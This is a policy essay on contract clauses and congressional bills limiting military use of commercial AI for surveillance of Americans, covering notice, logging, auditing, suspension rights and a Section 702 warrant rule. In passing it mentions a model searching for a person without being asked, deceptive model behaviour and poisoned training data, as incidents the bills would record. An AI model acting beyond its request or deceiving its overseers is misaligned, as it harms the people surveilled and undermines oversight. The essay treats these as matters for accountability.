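Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's wording protects "U.S. persons and nationals", while a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would cover "persons inside the United States". OpenAI's wording leaves out a foreign student in Ohio, and the bill leaves out an American in Paris. A vendor could write terms that protect both groups. Neither version helps people like the Istanbul businessman. In IViR's *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Kristina Irion objects that limiting only domestic surveillance leaves the rest of the world as a legitimate target.

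The ban would also need exceptions for warning victims, preventing deaths and following court orders. Some FBI queries, for example, look for people whom foreign hackers might be attacking. Without these exceptions, the ban would stop work that most critics of surveillance support.

This is probably the hardest term for the government to accept, since the February talks reportedly failed over bulk analysis of Americans' data. Yet Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* quotes Parnell as saying that the Pentagon has "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he added is illegal. If so, a ban would restrict the Pentagon very little, and its resistance suggests that it defines "mass surveillance" more narrowly than Anthropic does. Officials probably also fear the disputes that any new definition would bring.

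### Learning of a breach sooner

A vendor with a right to notice would have heard about the alert list in 2009. By then almost three years of improper comparisons had taken place, but the vendor could have checked whether its own software was making similar ones. Today the same right would cover the FISA Court's secret opinion of March 2026, which reportedly concerns search filters. The government could limit the risk of leaks by showing such rulings to one or two cleared employees, and it already trusts communications companies with secret directives.

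Notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In letters that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March, six Democratic senators asked OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and other suppliers how cleared engineers could alert executives who have no clearance. They also asked whether any contract stops the company from telling Congress about unlawful use. A good notice clause would name a cleared executive with the authority to suspend work and confirm that the company may report unlawful use to the congressional intelligence committees.

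Gillibrand's bill focuses more on incidents on the vendor's side, such as stolen model weights, poisoned training data and deceptive behavior by a model. Its list does not include unlawful surveillance by the department, although the defense secretary could add it under a catch-all provision.

Logging would help reviewers count what a model does. Suppose an agent asks a model who is helping the businessman, and the model runs 200 searches, 12 of them for Americans' email addresses. A useful log would record one request, 200 searches and 12 U.S.-person queries, along with the agent's reason for asking. Reviewers could use whichever count the law requires, and recount if a court later changed the definition. Justice Department lawyers could not do that for the FBI's filter, which left no record.

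Software can log searches automatically, but approvals take people's time. If a lawyer had to approve each of the 12 searches beforehand, an agent might wait days, or the lawyer might start approving everything. The parties could agree to log every search and require approval only before the agent reads messages about an American, though the law already requires more than that for the FBI. The log would also show whom an agency is investigating, so it would have to stay on classified networks. The vendor couldn't freely read it there, which is one reason to want an auditor.

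The inspector general's 2007 review of national security letters shows that outsiders can find violations that staff never reported. Inspections can also miss violations, as the NSA lawyers' sampling of internet metadata did for about five years. An auditor would therefore need access to the systems and the engineers who run them, not only to samples the agency provides.

The government controls clearances, so it could favor auditors who cause no trouble. To reduce that risk, it could clear several candidates and let the vendor choose one. The auditor could then tell the vendor, without disclosing classified details, whether a use complied with the rules. This would have helped in the example of the sister's undeleted messages.

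### Stopping one use, or excluding an agency

A right to suspend one use would let a vendor object without cutting off everyone at the Pentagon. The vendor might give a day's notice before stopping the disputed task, and an expert with a security clearance would then decide within a week whether it could resume. A senior official could override the suspension in writing if lives were at risk. Judge Walton's 2009 restrictions on the phone-records program had a similar exception.

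The phone companies' experience with exigent letters suggests that a right to stop access may not be enough. Their contracts required the FBI to serve legal papers before it received any records, but the companies supplied records without them. A vendor that depends on the government's business will hesitate to object. The contract could instead end access to a dataset automatically after, say, 30 days unless the agency has filed the required legal authority.

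Excluding an agency is easier to enforce, because the vendor only has to know whose accounts are using the model. Excluding the NSA would have kept a vendor out of the alert list, the upstream bundles and the excess metadata. It would also have denied the agency a useful tool for work that doesn't involve Americans' data, such as defending military networks.

An exclusion limited to particular agencies is weak because data moves between them. Analysts at the FBI and the CIA, for example, could once use unfiltered NSA results. A better exclusion would bar the model from Americans' FISA, Executive Order 12333 and purchased records wherever they are held. That requires agencies to label the data accurately, and in 2011 the NSA planned to leave most of its bundles unmarked.

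### Should companies set limits at all?

The best argument against vendor limits is democratic. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, writes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael making the same point, that no single company should control the military's rules.

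If vendors may restrict how the government uses their models, some may impose restrictions that supporters of Anthropic's might oppose. Rozenshtein imagines xAI refusing to let the government use its model for asylum cases or civil rights enforcement.

Tillipman replies in Washington Technology that sellers restrict the government's use of their products "all the time", for instance through standard commercial software terms. This answers the charge that Anthropic's demand was illegitimate, but the Pentagon still doesn't have to accept it, especially in other transaction agreements, where both sides can ask for anything.

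A restriction in a signed contract is partly a public decision, because officials answerable to an elected president agreed to it and can refuse to renew it. This argument would fail if every capable vendor insisted on the same limits, since officials would have no real choice, but in 2026 they had several options. Rozenshtein himself thinks that companies may keep their limits and the government may buy elsewhere, and he considered the threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk disproportionate.

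Whether a vendor could disable a tool in the middle of an operation depends on how it deploys its model. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it, while OpenAI says it controls safety systems that run while its model is in use. A contract can address this concern by letting the vendor suspend only the analysis of Americans' data, not use in combat operations. Terms requiring notice, logs and audits do not create this risk.

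The other practical objection is that a refusal accomplishes nothing because another vendor will accept. Rozenshtein predicted this a week before OpenAI accepted, and he was right that Anthropic's refusal could not constrain the government. But a company may refuse because it doesn't want to take part, even if the work goes ahead without it.

Replacing a vendor also takes time. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, although the press reports they cite about the difficulty of replacing it are from March. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee military AI. That would restore public control, but it would remove the vendor as a check on surveillance.

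Most participants in this argument agree that Congress should decide. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes the view of the policy analyst Daniel Castro that neither executive pressure nor private contracts should settle surveillance powers. Congress could take years to act, however. The six senators agreed that it has ultimate responsibility but thought it reasonable for vendors to insist on safeguards in the meantime.

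### The bills on military AI

A new statute would have an advantage over any contract term, because Google and xAI would benefit from it without renegotiating. Once Congress prohibits a practice, an "all lawful uses" clause no longer covers it.

Several senators introduced bills before the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its version of the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Three of them address surveillance:

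| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do about surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, March | Slotkin | bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, June | Gillibrand | bar mass domestic surveillance; require senior approval for "domestic person-based analysis" |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, June | Coons, Reed | bar mass surveillance of people inside the United States |

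Gillibrand's bill has the most detailed safeguards of the three. Before the military could use AI for domestic person-based analysis, an under secretary or higher-ranking official would have to confirm in writing that testing, legal review, logging and continuous monitoring were in place. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed such a tool, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the senator's office, presents the bill as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft about two Democratic bills, including hers, welcomed the effort, but some warned that loopholes could make the bills ineffective.

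The committee finished its draft of the defense bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft mostly followed the Coons-Reed bill, with the Republican majority's agreement. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Slotkin had told NOTUS, for *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that she expected the draft to include her own bill, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

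If the final law banned "mass" surveillance without defining it, the analyst could still profile sixty Americans. The committee's draft would also create a repository of incidents, including system failures and unintended behavior. If the repository covers intelligence tools, it might include a case where a model searched for the sister without being asked. No current agreement is known to require a record of that.

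The House passed its own defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House draft lacked the Senate draft's stronger rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons, according to ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. In July, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) described substantive measures on military AI in the final law as increasingly likely. Negotiators from both chambers were still reconciling the two texts on 18 November, and it is uncertain whether the final law will limit surveillance.

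### A warrant rule for Section 702

The same defense bill could also restore Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that in November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore and extend it, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). That figure is evidence that the collection is useful, but much weaker evidence for the value of warrantless searches for Americans, which a warrant rule would restrict.

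On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. They want Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search Section 702 data for Americans' private communications, and to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers. The foundation's Matthew Guariglia had argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026) that Congress should let the law lapse if it did not include a warrant requirement.

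A warrant rule would help a vendor because software could check compliance with it. The vendor could program its system to refuse any search for an American's messages that comes without a court order number, subject to emergency exceptions. Under the current standard, the system would have to judge whether an FBI agent's facts make a search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, which no classifier can do.

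The rule also would not cover foreigners or messages collected under Executive Order 12333, and purchased data would need the separate provision that the groups want. It would block many early searches that agencies run before they have probable cause.

### What could change in January

Democrats won both chambers in November and will control Congress from January 2027. The current bills expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Coons, Reed, Gillibrand and Slotkin would then be in the majority, which makes hearings and votes on military AI much more likely.

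Both parties are divided on surveillance reform. Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, supports Section 702. If he and its Republican supporters renew it before the new Congress arrives, reformers will lose their best chance to demand a warrant rule. If they fail, the government will need a new law by 17 March 2027 to avoid interrupting collection, and that deadline would give reformers considerable leverage. President Trump could still veto a bill he disliked, and an override would take two-thirds of each chamber. A warrant rule therefore seems more likely in early 2027 than at any time in 2026, though still far from certain.

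A vendor negotiating this winter doesn't know which surveillance law will apply to its contract by spring. It could ask for a right to reopen the agreement, or to suspend work on Americans' data, if Congress or the president replaces the rules in force when it signed. The government would lose nothing by agreeing to this if the law stayed the same or became stricter.
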